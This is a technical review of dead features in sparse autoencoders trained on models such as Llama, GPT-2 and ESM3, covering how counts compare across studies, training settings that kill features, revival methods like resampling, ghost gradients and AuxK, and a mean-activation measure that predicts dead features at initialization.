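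Bloom also used an extra training term meant to revive dead features, and found a bug in it after publishing. He then attributed the low number of dead features in later layers partly to using smaller dictionaries than his previous ones, which had about 50,000 features. The unused features at layer 0 seem to have hurt reconstruction little, because the dictionary still explained 99% of the variance there, more than at any other layer. This is consistent with 25,000 features being more than are needed to reconstruct this layer, although a dictionary can explain that much variance and still miss rare concepts.

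The strongest evidence that dead features are easier to avoid in language models comes from Simon and colleagues, who trained dictionaries without dead features for every language model in their main comparison. For many protein and vision models, even their best configuration left most features dead. The language-model result covers only one middle layer per model (layer 6 of GPT-2, layer 12 of Pythia-410M and layer 14 of ModernBERT-Large). They also searched over learning rates, so the result shows that such dictionaries are possible, but other learning rates might well produce dead features.

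For GPT-2, this agrees with Bloom, whose layer 6 dictionary also had no dead features. Neither result covers attention outputs, and Simon and colleagues' result leaves open what happens at GPT-2's early layers, where Bloom found dead features.

The 46% at the middle layer of Llama is an apparent counterexample, probably in large part because the settings differ. At $k = 64$, the value Simon and colleagues used, the dead share at that layer falls from 18.8% to 8.0% to 1.7% as the width goes from 65,536 to 32,768 to 16,384. Their dictionaries had only 8,192 features. If the trend continues, a Llama dictionary of that size would have very few dead features, and the two papers would roughly agree.

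Dead features are most common in the early layers of ESM3, and perhaps of GPT-2 small. In Llama's MLP outputs, they are most common at the end of the network. Layer 7 has the most among the three attention outputs in the matched experiment, and layer 15 has the most among the three residual streams when $k$ is 32 or 64. Three layers are too few to show whether layer 15 is part of a broad region with many dead features or just an unusual layer.

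### Which counts can be compared

The matched pairs in the Llama experiment are the fairest comparison available because only the site changes, while the model, text, width, sparsity and definition of a dead feature stay the same. Comparing dictionaries that differ in width and sparsity can reverse the result. At layer 15, a residual-stream dictionary with 65,536 features and $k = 32$ is 61% dead, while an attention dictionary with 16,384 features and $k = 128$ is only 15% dead. From those two numbers alone, a reader would wrongly conclude that the residual stream is more prone to dead features.

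Keeping the ratio of $k$ to width constant isn't enough either. Wang and colleagues' grid includes three settings in which each token activates about 0.2% of the dictionary. For the residual stream at layer 15, they give very different results:

| Width | $k$ | Dead share |
|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 32 | 27.0% |
| 32,768 | 64 | 8.0% |
| 65,536 | 128 | 0.4% |

A fair comparison needs the same $k$, the same width, and the same treatment of dead features during training. At layer 24 of ESM3, adding an auxiliary loss for dead features cut their final share from about 75% to about 25%. That drop is nearly as large as the difference between the model's early and late layers, so a count from a dictionary trained with the loss is a poor guide to how many features would be dead without it.

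Some counts with the same label measure different things. The attention dictionaries in *Gemma Scope* read the heads before their final linear map, while those in *Llama Scope* read the output after it, so a difference between the two collections could come from the map itself. Simon and colleagues found that 32.7% of features at GPT-2's layer 11 were dead-by-TopK at initialization, before any training, while Bloom's trained dictionary for the same layer had no dead features. These two counts aren't comparable because one was taken before training and the other after, and the autoencoders also differ in other ways.

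The selection rule can also change after training. He and colleagues trained with TopK but converted the finished autoencoders to JumpReLU, with a threshold that keeps 50 features active per token on average instead of exactly 50 on every token. A feature that is dead under TopK can therefore become active after the conversion. Others can become dead, because TopK selects weak features on tokens where little else is active, and the threshold may remove them. Since the same weights can have different shares of dead features under the two rules, researchers should state which rule they used for the count.

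The difference in sample size can't explain the high share of dead features in Llama's attention outputs, because counting over fewer of the same tokens could not have lowered that share.

Dead-feature rates may not be comparable even between two experiments in the same paper. Besides the grid, Wang and colleagues trained another series of dictionaries on the attention output at layer 15, also with 32,768 features. Both are supposed to follow the same training recipe. In that series, 37% of features were dead at $k = 60$, while in the grid 55% were dead at $k = 64$, although more active features per token should mean fewer dead ones. Random variation probably doesn't explain the difference, because three seeds at $k = 60$ differed by only about half a percentage point. Something else must have differed between the runs. Comparisons within the matched pairs are still valid if each pair came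 from the same batch of runs, but a gap of 15 or 20 points between different experiments may have nothing to do with the layer or site.

The safest way to compare layers of your own model is to train all the autoencoders together, with the same width, $k$, text and number of training steps, and with activations scaled to the same average length. The count of dead features should then use the same tokens for every layer. The comparison should also be repeated at a second value of $k$, because changing $k$ was enough to reverse the order of two attention layers in Llama. Counting too early could also mislead. He and colleagues noticed that with $k$ fixed from the start, some features did not activate until about halfway through training, so they started with a much larger $k$ and reduced it over the first 10% of training.

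## Finding features killed by training, and reviving them

Training settings can kill features in any layer, even one where another run leaves almost none dead. Wang and colleagues trained a residual-stream dictionary with 65,536 features and $k = 128$ at layer 15 of Llama-3.1-8B, and only 0.4% of its features were dead. Chaudhry, Yano and Monod (2026), in *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained one twice as wide with the same $k$ at layer 16 of the same model, and 80% of its features were dead. Width alone probably doesn't explain the difference, because doubling the width from 32,768 to 65,536 raised the share of dead features in Wang and colleagues' dictionaries by only 0.3 percentage points. The two groups also used different text and scaled the activations differently, but such a large gap between neighbouring layers suggests that the training procedure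 matters a great deal.

### Settings that kill features

A strong L1 penalty can kill features before they have learned anything. Let $r$ be the error that remains on some input when feature $i$ is switched off, and let its decoder direction $v_i$ have length 1. The activation that minimises $\lVert r - z_i v_i\rVert^2 + \lambda z_i$ is

$$z_i = \max\!\big(0,\; v_i\cdot r - \lambda/2\big).$$

If $v_i \cdot r$ stays below $\lambda/2$ on every input, the best activation for this feature is always zero. Directions are random at the start of training, and in 4,096 dimensions a random direction typically captures only about 1/64 of the error's length. A penalty that would be harmless to a trained feature can therefore kill the same feature early in training. Anthropic's April 2024 settings raised $\lambda$ from zero to its final value over the first 5% of training. By January 2025, Anthropic was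 raising it over the whole run.

A high learning rate can kill a feature in a single step. If an update pushes the feature's pre-activation below zero on every input, the reconstruction loss provides no gradient to raise it again. In the April 2024 settings, activations are scaled so that their entries are around 1, and encoder directions start with a length of about 0.1, so a typical pre-activation is also about 0.1. Adam, the usual optimizer, moves each weight by roughly the learning rate even when the gradient is small. At the default rate of 0.00005 and with 4,096 dimensions, one step can therefore change a pre-activation by up to about 0.2. Features can survive steps of this size, since under 1% were dead at the end of training with these settings, but a rate ten times higher would allow a change of about 2.

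Adam also keeps moving a weight for a while after its gradient reaches zero. With the usual momentum of 0.9, this extra movement can total about nine times the last step, so a feature that has just died may drift further from the threshold.

Gao and colleagues found that the largest learning rate at which training converges falls as $1/\sqrt{n}$ for a dictionary of $n$ features, so a dictionary four times as wide needs about half the rate. They also noticed informally that lowering the learning rate partway through some runs reduced the number of dead features.

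A very small $k$ leaves few activations to share among the features. With $k = 32$ and 2 million features, the average feature is active on only about one token in 65,000. The activations are also shared unequally. *Adaptive Sparse Allocation with Mutual Choice & Feature Choice Sparse Autoencoders* (Ayonrinde, 2024) suggests that features with high activations early in training receive the most gradient, which improves them and makes them active even more often.

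Raising $k$ doesn't always help, though. It sharply reduced the share of dead features in Wang and colleagues' experiments, but in Chaudhry and colleagues' experiments on the small language model Pythia-70M, the smallest $k$ had the fewest, with 2.3% dead at $k = 16$, 13.9% at 32 and 12.0% at 128.

A dictionary can also be too wide, either for what the layer contains or for the length of the training run. If the live features already reconstruct the layer well, the remaining error may be too small or too irregular for another feature to learn from. Even if the layer contains more concepts, some may appear too rarely during training for a feature to learn them. The Llama run of Chaudhry and colleagues used about 400 million tokens, so a concept that appears once in 10 million tokens would have appeared only about 40 times. They name this as one possible reason many features stayed dead under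 their method too.

Training per feature also tends to shrink as dictionaries grow. Gao and colleagues found that the number of tokens needed for convergence grows as about $n^{0.6}$ for GPT-2 small and $n^{0.65}$ for GPT-4, where $n$ is the number of features. A dictionary ten times as wide therefore needs only about 4 to 4.5 times as many tokens to converge, so each feature has, on average, less than half as many activations to learn from. They note that this trend must break down at some width, because otherwise the training signal per feature would approach zero.

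The best-known figures on width date from 2024. In Templeton and colleagues' dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet, the dead share rose from 2% at 1 million features to 65% at 34 million, so the largest dictionary had only about twelve times as many live features as the smallest. Gao and colleagues found only 7% dead in a 16-million-feature dictionary for GPT-4. Both groups counted a feature as dead after 10 million tokens without activation. Gao and colleagues' figure of up to 90% comes from a 2-million-feature dictionary for GPT-2 small, trained without countermeasures. (Ayonrinde's comparison table lists that figure under 16 million features.) The two groups studied different models and used different selection rules, but the results show that a very wide dictionary doesn't have to be mostly dead.

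### When feature directions are too similar

Chaudhry and colleagues argue that common remedies, such as giving dead features new weights or replacing the L1 penalty with a hard selection rule like TopK, treat only the symptoms. They think features die because the L1 penalty requires something the encoder can't compute, especially when many decoder directions are similar. They call the result feature starvation.

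Suppose two decoder directions are $v_1 = (1, 0)$ and $v_2 = (0.995, 0.1)$, with a cosine similarity of 0.995, and the penalty is very small. The best activations for the input $(1, 0)$ are 1 for feature 1 and 0 for feature 2. For the input $(0.995, 0.1)$, they are 0 and 1. The activations swap even though the inputs are only 0.1 apart. Halving the angle between the directions would cause the same swap over about half the distance.

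An iterative algorithm could find these activations by solving the L1 problem separately for each input, but a sparse autoencoder has to produce them in one step, with a linear map followed by a ReLU. Lowering feature 1's pre-activation by 1 over a distance of 0.1 requires an encoder direction with a length of at least 10. Chaudhry and colleagues argue that gradient descent keeps the weights smaller than this, so the encoder can't follow the swap and ends up pushing one feature's pre-activation below zero, where it stays. Their theorems cover the stability of the best activations for a fixed dictionary, but they don't prove that instability kills features.

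Their remedy is the adaptive elastic net, which changes the training objective to

$$\tfrac12\lVert x-\hat x\rVert^2 \;+\; \lambda_1\sum_i \omega_i\,|z_i| \;+\; \lambda_2\sum_i z_i^2 .$$

The first term is the usual reconstruction error. The second is an L1 penalty with a separate weight $\omega_i$ for each feature. To set it, the method keeps a running average $m_i$ of each feature's activation and compares it with $m_{\text{ref}}$, the average over the most active 5% of features. With the settings used on Llama, and leaving out a small constant that prevents division by zero,

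$$\omega_i = \sqrt{m_{\text{ref}}/m_i}\,,\quad\text{limited to between } 0.01 \text{ and } 10.$$

Very active features have a low penalty weight, so the penalty shrinks their activations less. A nearly silent feature has ten times the standard weight, which could easily kill it early in training. The method therefore starts with equal weights for all features and phases in the individual weights later.

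The third term makes the best activations change more smoothly as the input changes. If two similar features share an activation of 1 equally, they add $0.5^2 + 0.5^2 = 0.5$ to the sum of squares, while a single feature with an activation of 1 adds 1. The term therefore favours sharing activation between similar features over switching suddenly from one to the other. Chaudhry and colleagues prove that, with the weights $\omega_i$ fixed, the best activations change by at most $1/(2\sqrt{2\lambda_2})$ times the change in the input.

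With $\lambda_2 = 10^{-4}$, the value they used on Llama, this limit is about 35, which would still allow the swap in the example. For a single pair of features, the third term becomes the main stabilising influence only when the two features' cosine similarity is above about 0.9998. Some pairs in their TopK dictionaries were that similar, but the guarantee is weak for most other pairs.

They compared the method with TopK on synthetic data and on two language models, without using AuxK or resampling for either:

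| Data | Active features, about | Dead, TopK | Dead, elastic net | Variance explained, TopK | Variance explained, elastic net |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, coherence 0.9 | 16 | 97.7% | 40.9% | 47% | 51% |
| Synthetic, coherence 0.9 | 32 | 96.5% | 41.0% | 55% | 67% |
| Pythia-70M, layer 3 | 16 | 2.3% | 6.6% | 68% | 63% |
| Pythia-70M, layer 3 | 32 | 13.9% | 1.3% | 76% | 72% |
| Pythia-70M, layer 3 | 128 | 12.0% | 3.1% | 90% | 85% |
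| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 16 | 32 | 88.0% | 55.4% | 51% | 20% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 16 | 64 | 80.2% | 45.0% | 58% | 40% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 16 | 128 | 80.3% | 39.3% | 66% | 47% |

The synthetic data used 1,024 known directions in 256 dimensions. Each direction combined a random part of its own with a part shared by all, and coherence set the expected similarity between any two directions. At zero coherence, all the methods worked reasonably well. At 0.9, the elastic net had far fewer dead features than TopK and reconstructed the data better.

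However, this experiment may not isolate similarity as the cause. If the activations used to generate the data were all positive, like those of a real sparse autoencoder, every sample also had a large component along the common direction. That would give the data a large mean, which can kill features on its own.

The comparison is also an indirect test of the theory, because TopK has no L1 penalty. Chaudhry and colleagues explain the Pythia results by saying that the method penalizes highly active features more strongly, which leaves room for others. This conflicts with the formula, in which $\omega_i$ is smallest for those features. The squared term does penalize strong activations more, so it more plausibly explains the wider use of the dictionary.

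On both language models, the elastic net explained less variance than TopK. The difference was largest on Llama with about 32 active features, where the elastic net had nearly four times as many live features (about 58,000 against 16,000) but explained only 20% of the variance, compared with 51% for TopK. A comparison with TopK plus AuxK would be more informative, since AuxK is a common remedy and adds little computation.

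### Resampling

Resampling gives dead features new weights and lets training continue. Bricken and colleagues do this at a few fixed points during training:

1. Find the features that have been silent for a set number of training steps.
2. Measure the loss $L(x)$ on a large random set of inputs.
3. For each dead feature, draw one of these inputs with probability proportional to $L(x)^2$, so that poorly reconstructed inputs come up more often.
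4. Set the decoder direction to $v_i = x/\lVert x\rVert$. Point the encoder direction the same way, with a fifth of the average length of the live features' encoder directions.
5. Set the feature's encoder bias to zero and clear the optimizer's stored momentum for all the weights it has replaced.

The dead feature receives no gradient before the reset, but afterwards all its weights receive the ordinary gradient if it is active on some inputs. The short encoder direction keeps its first activations small, which limits the disruption to the rest of the dictionary. But under TopK, a feature with small pre-activations may never rank among the top $k$.

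The extra computation is modest, since step 2 needs only an occasional pass over a sample. The method also worked well for Gao and colleagues, who resampled four times while training their ReLU and other non-TopK autoencoders on GPT-2 small. These had few dead features, about as many as their TopK autoencoders or fewer. But Anthropic reported in January 2024 that more than half the features in very large autoencoders could die despite resampling.

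The choice of new weights may matter. In *Open Source Replication & Commentary on Anthropic's Dictionary Learning Paper*, Nanda gave dead features fresh random weights instead of following the full procedure. About 60% of his features were ultra-low frequency, compared with 7% in one of Bricken and colleagues' autoencoders, where another 4% were dead. He suggested the simpler reset as a possible reason for the difference, but he didn't test the two versions side by side.

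### Ghost gradients

In January 2024, Anthropic proposed a loss that trains dead features continuously. It counts a feature as dead after 2 million tokens without an activation. On each input, it first computes the normal error $e = x - \hat x$, then runs the dead features separately with an exponential in place of the ReLU:

$$g = \sum_{i\ \text{dead}} \exp(a_i)\,v_i, \qquad s = \frac{\lVert e\rVert}{2\lVert g\rVert}, \qquad L_{\text{ghost}} = c\,\lVert e - s\,g\rVert^2 .$$

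The factor $s$ makes the dead features' combined output half as long as the error, and $c$ makes the extra loss equal in size to the normal reconstruction loss. The training code treats both as constants when it computes gradients. The gradient on a dead feature's encoder direction is then

$$\frac{\partial L_{\text{ghost}}}{\partial w_i} = -2\,c\,s\;\big[v_i\cdot(e-s\,g)\big]\;\exp(a_i)\;(x-b).$$

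For a dead feature, the selection factor is zero in the gradient of the normal loss, but here it is $\exp(a_i)$, which is always positive. The feature's encoder bias and decoder direction also receive gradient. But $\exp(a_i)$ shrinks quickly as the pre-activation falls, so the dead features closest to activating receive most of the gradient.

Training doesn't always raise the dead features' pre-activations, although Anthropic says it tends to because $s\,g$ is shorter than the error. Increasing all the dead outputs together reduces the loss only if $g$ points within 60 degrees of $e$. At first, the combined output of many random features is likely to be almost perpendicular to the error, so the method raises the features that point towards the error and lowers many of the others.

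Anthropic initially reported very few dead features, often none. With the same number of live features, its autoencoders performed at least as well as those trained with resampling. The method roughly doubled the computation, but Anthropic considered this worthwhile if the alternative was a larger dictionary with half its features dead.

Anthropic soon became less confident in ghost gradients. In February, it reported a bug that had marked every feature as dead for the first part of training. Fixing the bug made the training loss worse, so some of the benefit may have come from applying the extra loss to all features at the start. The method helped a lot on one-layer models but made little difference in early tests on larger ones. In March, after other fixes and changes, Anthropic no longer saw meaningful improvements from several earlier techniques, and it added a notice to the January note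 saying that its views on ghost gradients had changed.

By April, Anthropic used neither ghost gradients nor resampling, because fewer than 1% of its features were dead at the end of training. The new settings included the gradual L1 penalty, a learning rate that falls to zero over the last 20% of training, and encoder directions that start as copies of the decoder directions. Anthropic had not tested every change separately, so it is unclear how much each one helped. Dead features also remained a problem at some scales. For example, 35% of the features in Templeton and colleagues' 4-million-feature dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet were dead.

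### AuxK

AuxK, the auxiliary loss of Gao and colleagues, also trains dead features on the error, but costs much less. It counts a feature as dead after about 10 million silent tokens. On each input, it takes the $k_{\text{aux}}$ dead features with the highest pre-activations, typically 512, and uses only these to reconstruct the error $e$:

$$\hat e = \sum_{i\,\in\,\text{top }k_{\text{aux}}\text{ dead}} z_i\,v_i, \qquad L_{\text{total}} = \lVert x-\hat x\rVert^2 + \alpha\,\lVert e-\hat e\rVert^2, \qquad \alpha \approx 1/32 .$$

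If a selected dead feature has a positive pre-activation, both of its directions receive gradient. From the auxiliary term $\lVert e-\hat e\rVert^2$, with $e$ held fixed, these gradients are

$$-2\,z_i\,(e-\hat e)\ \text{ for } v_i, \qquad -2\,\big[v_i\cdot(e-\hat e)\big]\,(x-b)\ \text{ for } w_i .$$

AuxK can lower a dead feature's pre-activation as well as raise it. In the earlier example with four features and $k = 1$, input A left an error of $(0, 0.5)$. With $k_{\text{aux}} = 1$, AuxK selects feature 3, whose pre-activation is 2.2. Its decoder direction $(0.6, 0.8)$ would reduce the error most with an activation of 0.4, so AuxK lowers the pre-activation on this input. It also turns the decoder direction towards $(0, 1)$, the direction of the error. If other inputs leave a larger error in that direction, feature 3 can learn to respond to them, and it becomes live again once it outranks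 one of the features that TopK currently selects.

AuxK adds only about 10% to the computation because it reuses the pre-activations from the normal pass. Very rarely, in large runs, it produces an undefined number, which Gao and colleagues replace with zero to keep training from collapsing. Because AuxK selects features by rank, as TopK does, a dead feature that never ranks among the top $k_{\text{aux}}$ dead ones gets no gradient from it. AuxK can also fail in layers where a large mean activation keeps pre-activations negative.

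Gao and colleagues tested their countermeasures on the 2-million-feature dictionary for GPT-2 small. Most of the reduction in dead features came from combining AuxK with an encoder that starts as a copy of the decoder. This initialization probably helps because each feature's decoder direction then has a positive component along any centred input that activates the feature. Adding the feature therefore moves the reconstruction in the right direction from the first step. If the encoder and decoder directions were unrelated, adding it would move the reconstruction in the wrong direction about half the time.

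AuxK also works outside language models, but less completely. When Simon and colleagues used it on the protein model ESM3, about a quarter of the features were still dead.

### Catching features before they die

AuxK ignores a feature until it has been silent for millions of tokens. Ayonrinde applies the same kind of loss earlier, to features that are still active but unusually rarely. In existing dictionaries, he found that the frequency of the feature ranked $r$, counting from the most frequent, roughly follows Zipf's law, which also describes word frequencies:

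$$f_r \approx \frac{C}{(r+\beta)^{\alpha_Z}}, \qquad \alpha_Z \approx 1,\ \ \beta \approx 6.8 \text{ for GPT-2 small.}$$

The least frequent features fall below the curve. Ayonrinde calls a feature "dying" if it is among the rarest 25% and its frequency is under 60% of what the curve predicts. His loss, `aux_zipf_loss`, reconstructs the error from the top $k_{\text{aux}}$ dying features, which receive gradient in both directions, as under AuxK. The overhead should be similar to AuxK's, plus that of tracking frequencies.

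He trained dictionaries on layer 6 of GPT-2 small and found fewer dead features with this loss than without it. But his table also lists 0% dead for TopK at about 6,000 features, so the loss could not reduce dead features below what AuxK achieves at that width. Treating every rare feature as failing is also risky. A feature that accurately detects a rare concept may be below the curve simply because the concept is rare, and the loss would then train it to reconstruct unrelated errors.

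Ayonrinde's Feature Choice autoencoder prevents dead features by changing the selection rule. It chooses the best tokens in a batch for each feature, whereas TopK chooses the best features for each token. Every feature is therefore active in every batch and receives gradient without an auxiliary loss. In practice, he first trains with both auxiliary losses and a looser rule that chooses the highest pre-activations across the whole batch, then fine-tunes with Feature Choice.

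The resulting 0% dead share is weak evidence of feature quality, because an untrained dictionary would also score 0% under this rule. Ayonrinde lists 0% in his table even for 16 million and 34 million features, but in his experimental setup he describes dictionaries at most 32 times as wide as GPT-2 small's activations, or about 25,000 features. At that width, the Zipf formula and his sparsity setting would require even the rarest feature to be active on roughly one token in a thousand. If that feature's concept occurs once in a million tokens, nearly all its activations must be on tokens where the concept is absent.

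Other losses raise the pre-activations directly. The Kempner Institute's *Handling Dead Codes in SAEs* provides code that finds every feature with no activation in the current batch and subtracts a small multiple of its average pre-activation from the loss. This adds almost no computation. The extra term gives the decoder no gradient, and its gradient on the encoder direction is proportional to minus the batch average of $x - b$. Training therefore moves all the silent features in the same direction, regardless of what the autoencoder has failed to reconstruct.

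A single batch is also a very short window. In a batch of 4,096 tokens, a healthy feature that is active once in 100,000 tokens would count as dead about 96% of the time. The Kempner Institute recommends a small coefficient for the term, between 0.0001 and 0.001, and suggests phasing the term out once dictionary use has settled. It also warns that the dead count can fall only because the term has created "dense" noise.

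Anthropic used a related term in January 2025, which it called the pre-act loss and described as extremely helpful in reducing dead features. Written with the pre-activation $a_i$ and the JumpReLU threshold $\theta_i$, it is

$$\lambda_P\sum_i \max(0,\ \theta_i-a_i)\,\lVert v_i\rVert, \qquad \lambda_P = 3\times10^{-6}.$$

This term raises the pre-activations of features that are below their thresholds, and lowers those thresholds. The coefficient is tiny because almost every feature is inactive on almost every token. Anthropic's published formula has the activation $z_i$ in place of the pre-activation $a_i$, but the term's name suggests that Anthropic meant $a_i$. This is worth checking before implementing the formula, because $z_i$ is zero for an inactive feature, so the term would give no gradient to that feature's encoder direction.

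The same settings also initialize each encoder bias so that its feature is active on a fraction $10{,}000/n$ of a sample of the data, where $n$ is the number of features. In a dictionary of 1 million features, each feature starts out active on about 1% of inputs. Anthropic thinks this initialization is important for avoiding dead features.

### Useful or merely active?

A dictionary with fewer dead features can still be worse. Ayonrinde compared two versions of Feature Choice, neither of which leaves any features dead. When he forced all features to be active equally often, the reconstruction preserved over 10% less of the model's performance than when feature frequencies followed a Zipf distribution.

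The evidence for AuxK is more encouraging. Gao and colleagues found a single hump in their histogram of feature frequencies, without the separate low-frequency group that Bricken and colleagues had seen. Most of the features in their GPT-2 dictionaries seemed interpretable to them, even on randomly chosen activations. Both findings are about whole dictionaries, however, so the dictionaries could still contain a minority of poor revived features.

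Revived features are fairly easy to test separately if the training script logs every feature that was dead at some point. For the logged features that are live again after training, researchers can compute the average squared activation, $\mathbb{E}[z_i^2]$, on held-out text. Gao and colleagues use this as an approximate measure of how much a feature contributes to reconstruction. Researchers can then switch off all the revived features at once, record how much the reconstruction error rises, and repeat this with an equal number of features that never died and fire at similar frequencies. If the error rises much less for the revived group, those features are mostly firing without contributing much to reconstruction. A person should also read a few dozen random activations from each group, because a feature can reduce the error without having a clear meaning.

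### Counting at step zero

It is easier to choose a revival method after finding out whether training killed the features or they were dead from the start. To find out, researchers can count the dead features before and after training, using the same tokens, threshold and selection rule. The first count should use weights saved after initialization, including any starting bias computed from data, but before the first update. Resampling and auxiliary losses should be off for this run, since they would revive some of the features and obscure the cause.

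The two totals aren't enough. Suppose 30% of features are dead at step zero and 32% after training. These could be mostly the same features, or training could have revived one group and killed another. If being dead at the start made no difference to a feature's chance of being dead at the end, about 10% of all features would be dead in both counts. The comparison therefore has to be made feature by feature:

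| At step zero | After training | What probably happened | What to try |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live | Dead | Training killed it | A lower learning rate, a slower rise in the penalty, a larger $k$, a narrower dictionary or a longer run |
| Dead | Dead | It never started learning | Check the layer's mean activation and the number of directions its activations use |
| Dead | Live | Changes in the shared bias or in other features revived it | Check whether it is useful |
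| Live | Live | It survived, or died and recovered | Nothing, unless it is rarely active |

Counting dead features a few times during training helps identify the setting that kills them. The counts should start early, because Gao and colleagues saw the number of dead features spike near the beginning and then generally fall when they used AuxK, a copied encoder or both. If features die in the first few hundred steps, while the penalty is still close to zero, the learning rate may be too high. If they start dying only as the penalty rises, the penalty is the more likely cause. A short second run from the same starting weights, with only the suspected setting changed, can confirm the cause.

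## Testing a layer for a large mean activation

When features are dead before training starts, a common cause is the layer's mean activation. In some layers, a few dimensions have large, nearly constant values on every token. These values add a nearly constant amount to each feature's pre-activation, and if that amount is negative enough, no token can activate the feature.

Simon and colleagues derived the share of features that start out dead in this way from a single number, the outlier severity γ. Measuring γ takes one pass over a batch of activations and can be done before training an autoencoder.

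### A constant shift and a varying signal

Let $\mu$ be the layer's average activation vector, and let $\sigma$ be the vector of standard deviations, one per dimension. Autoencoders often start with their biases at zero, so the pre-activation of feature $i$ is simply $w_i \cdot x$. It splits into two parts:

$$a_i(x) \;=\; \underbrace{w_i\cdot\mu}_{\text{shift } s_i} \;+\; \underbrace{w_i\cdot(x-\mu)}_{\text{signal } r_i(x)}.$$

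The shift is the same on every token, while the signal depends on the token. Their relative size decides whether the feature can respond to the text at all, and γ measures it for the layer as a whole:

$$\gamma = \frac{\lVert\mu\rVert}{\lVert\sigma\rVert}.$$

Suppose a layer has 1,024 dimensions. One of them is always close to 1,000, and the others vary around zero with a standard deviation of 1. If encoder directions have length 1, the signal also has a standard deviation of about 1. A feature with a weight of −0.01 on the constant dimension has a shift of −10, so no realistic signal can make its pre-activation positive. With a weight of +0.01, the shift is +10 and the pre-activation is positive on every token.

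Most features in this layer are more extreme than that. A random direction in 1,024 dimensions typically has weights of about 1/32, so a typical shift is about 31 in either direction. γ is also about 31 here, since $\lVert\mu\rVert$ is 1,000 and $\lVert\sigma\rVert$ is about 32. It would be the same if the mean were spread across ten dimensions, at 316 each, instead of concentrated in one.

Features that point strongly towards $\mu$ tend to be active on almost every input. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) reports that a group of very frequently active features in the Gemma Scope autoencoders have decoder directions that line up with the shared bias. We would expect this if the features help reconstruct the average activation, but the alignment doesn't show how it arose.

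### How many features start out dead

The derivation needs one fact about random vectors. If an encoder direction is a random vector of length 1 in $d$ dimensions, its dot product with any fixed vector is approximately normal, with mean zero and a standard deviation equal to the fixed vector's length divided by $\sqrt d$. For the shift, the fixed vector is $\mu$. For the signal, it is $x-\mu$, whose squared length averages $\lVert\sigma\rVert^2$, the sum of the variances. So, roughly,

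$$s_i \sim \mathcal N\!\left(0,\ \frac{\lVert\mu\rVert^2}{d}\right), \qquad r_i(x) \sim \mathcal N\!\left(0,\ \frac{\lVert\sigma\rVert^2}{d}\right).$$

A feature is dead-by-ReLU if its shift is so negative that the largest signal in the sample can't bring it above zero. Over $N$ tokens, the largest signal is about $C$ standard deviations, where $C$ is the level that one token in $N$ exceeds:

$$C = \Phi^{-1}\!\left(1-\frac1N\right).$$

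Here $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. For the 100,000 examples that Simon and colleagues use, $C$ is 4.26. The feature is therefore dead if $s_i < -C\lVert\sigma\rVert/\sqrt d$. Dividing both sides by the standard deviation of the shifts, $\lVert\mu\rVert/\sqrt d$, gives

$$P(\text{dead-by-ReLU}) = \Phi\!\left(-\frac{C}{\gamma}\right).$$

The number of dimensions cancels out, so the same formula applies to narrow and wide models. Sample size also has little effect, since $C$ rises only from 3.72 to 4.75 as the sample grows from 10,000 to 1 million tokens.

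With TopK, a feature also has to rank among the top $k$ of $n$ on at least one token. When γ is large, the shifts differ from each other far more than any signal can make up for, so nearly the same $k$ features win on every token. The level that a feature has to reach is then roughly constant. It is the shift that only a fraction $k/n$ of features exceed, or $t\lVert\mu\rVert/\sqrt d$ with

$$t = \Phi^{-1}\!\left(1-\frac kn\right).$$

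A feature is dead if its shift plus its largest signal falls short of this level, that is, if $s_i < t\lVert\mu\rVert/\sqrt d - C\lVert\sigma\rVert/\sqrt d$. Dividing by $\lVert\mu\rVert/\sqrt d$ again gives

$$P(\text{dead-by-TopK}) \approx \Phi\!\left(t-\frac{C}{\gamma}\right).$$

With $k = 64$ and $n = 8{,}192$, $t$ is 2.42. The two formulas then give these shares before training:

| γ | Never positive (dead-by-ReLU) | Never in the top 64 |
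|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 0% | 3% |
| 2 | 2% | 61% |
| 5 | 20% | 94% |
| 8 | 30% | 97% |
| 15 | 39% | 98% |
| Limit for very large γ | 50% | 99.2% |

The columns overlap, so adding them would count some features twice. A feature whose pre-activation is never positive also never reaches the top 64, so at γ = 5 the 94% consists of about 20% whose pre-activations are never positive and about 74% whose pre-activations are sometimes positive but never reach the top 64. Simon and colleagues use "dead-by-TopK" for the whole right-hand column and, in some figures, for only the second group, so comparing their numbers requires checking which meaning applies.

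Under TopK, most of the increase in dead features happens at fairly small values of γ. The predicted share of dead features rises from 3% at γ = 1 to 61% at γ = 2, although the formula is only rough in this range because the features TopK selects still vary from token to token.

Widening the dictionary increases the share of dead features. If $k$ stays at 64 while the dictionary grows from 8,192 to 131,072 features, $t$ rises to about 3.3. At γ = 5, the formula then predicts about 950 live features instead of 480, so a dictionary sixteen times as wide has only about twice as many features that can start learning.

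### Measuring γ

γ can be measured by collecting activations from a few thousand tokens, spread over many documents, and computing the average and standard deviation of each dimension. The sample average is off by roughly $\lVert\sigma\rVert/\sqrt M$ for $M$ independent tokens, so with 1,000 tokens the error in γ is only about 0.03 when γ is small.

Normalising the activations first matters much more. Simon and colleagues apply layer normalisation to each token before computing the averages, which puts all activation vectors on the same scale. With zero biases, multiplying a token's activation by ten multiplies every feature's pre-activation by ten, so the features' signs and ranking stay the same, but the standard deviations increase. Without normalisation, a layer where some tokens have much longer vectors than others can therefore have a deceptively low γ.

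Normalisation typically raises γ by a factor of 1.1 for ESM3, the protein model, 2.5 for GPT-2, and 5.3 for DINOv3-7B, a vision model. In one DINOv3-7B layer, the factor is almost 17. Without normalisation, DINOv3-7B layers with a higher γ tended to have fewer dead features, the opposite of the expected relation. The normalisation is only for the measurement, and the autoencoder can still train on the original activations.

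### Does the formula hold?

Simon and colleagues tested it first on artificial data, where they could set γ directly. Each sample was a sum of 5 out of 100 known directions in 50 dimensions, plus a constant in one dimension. Raising the constant raised the share of dead features every time. The ReLU formula matched the counts closely, and so did the TopK formula once γ was above about 3. The share of dead features also followed γ when they used other dictionary widths and other values of $k$, and when they held the constant fixed and changed the spread of the data instead.

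They then measured γ and counted dead features at initialization in 454 layers from 19 models of language, images, proteins and DNA. The rank correlation between γ and the share of dead features was 0.82 for dead-by-ReLU and 0.89 for dead-by-TopK, where 1 would mean that both rank the layers identically. They fitted nothing to the data, which makes the result more convincing.

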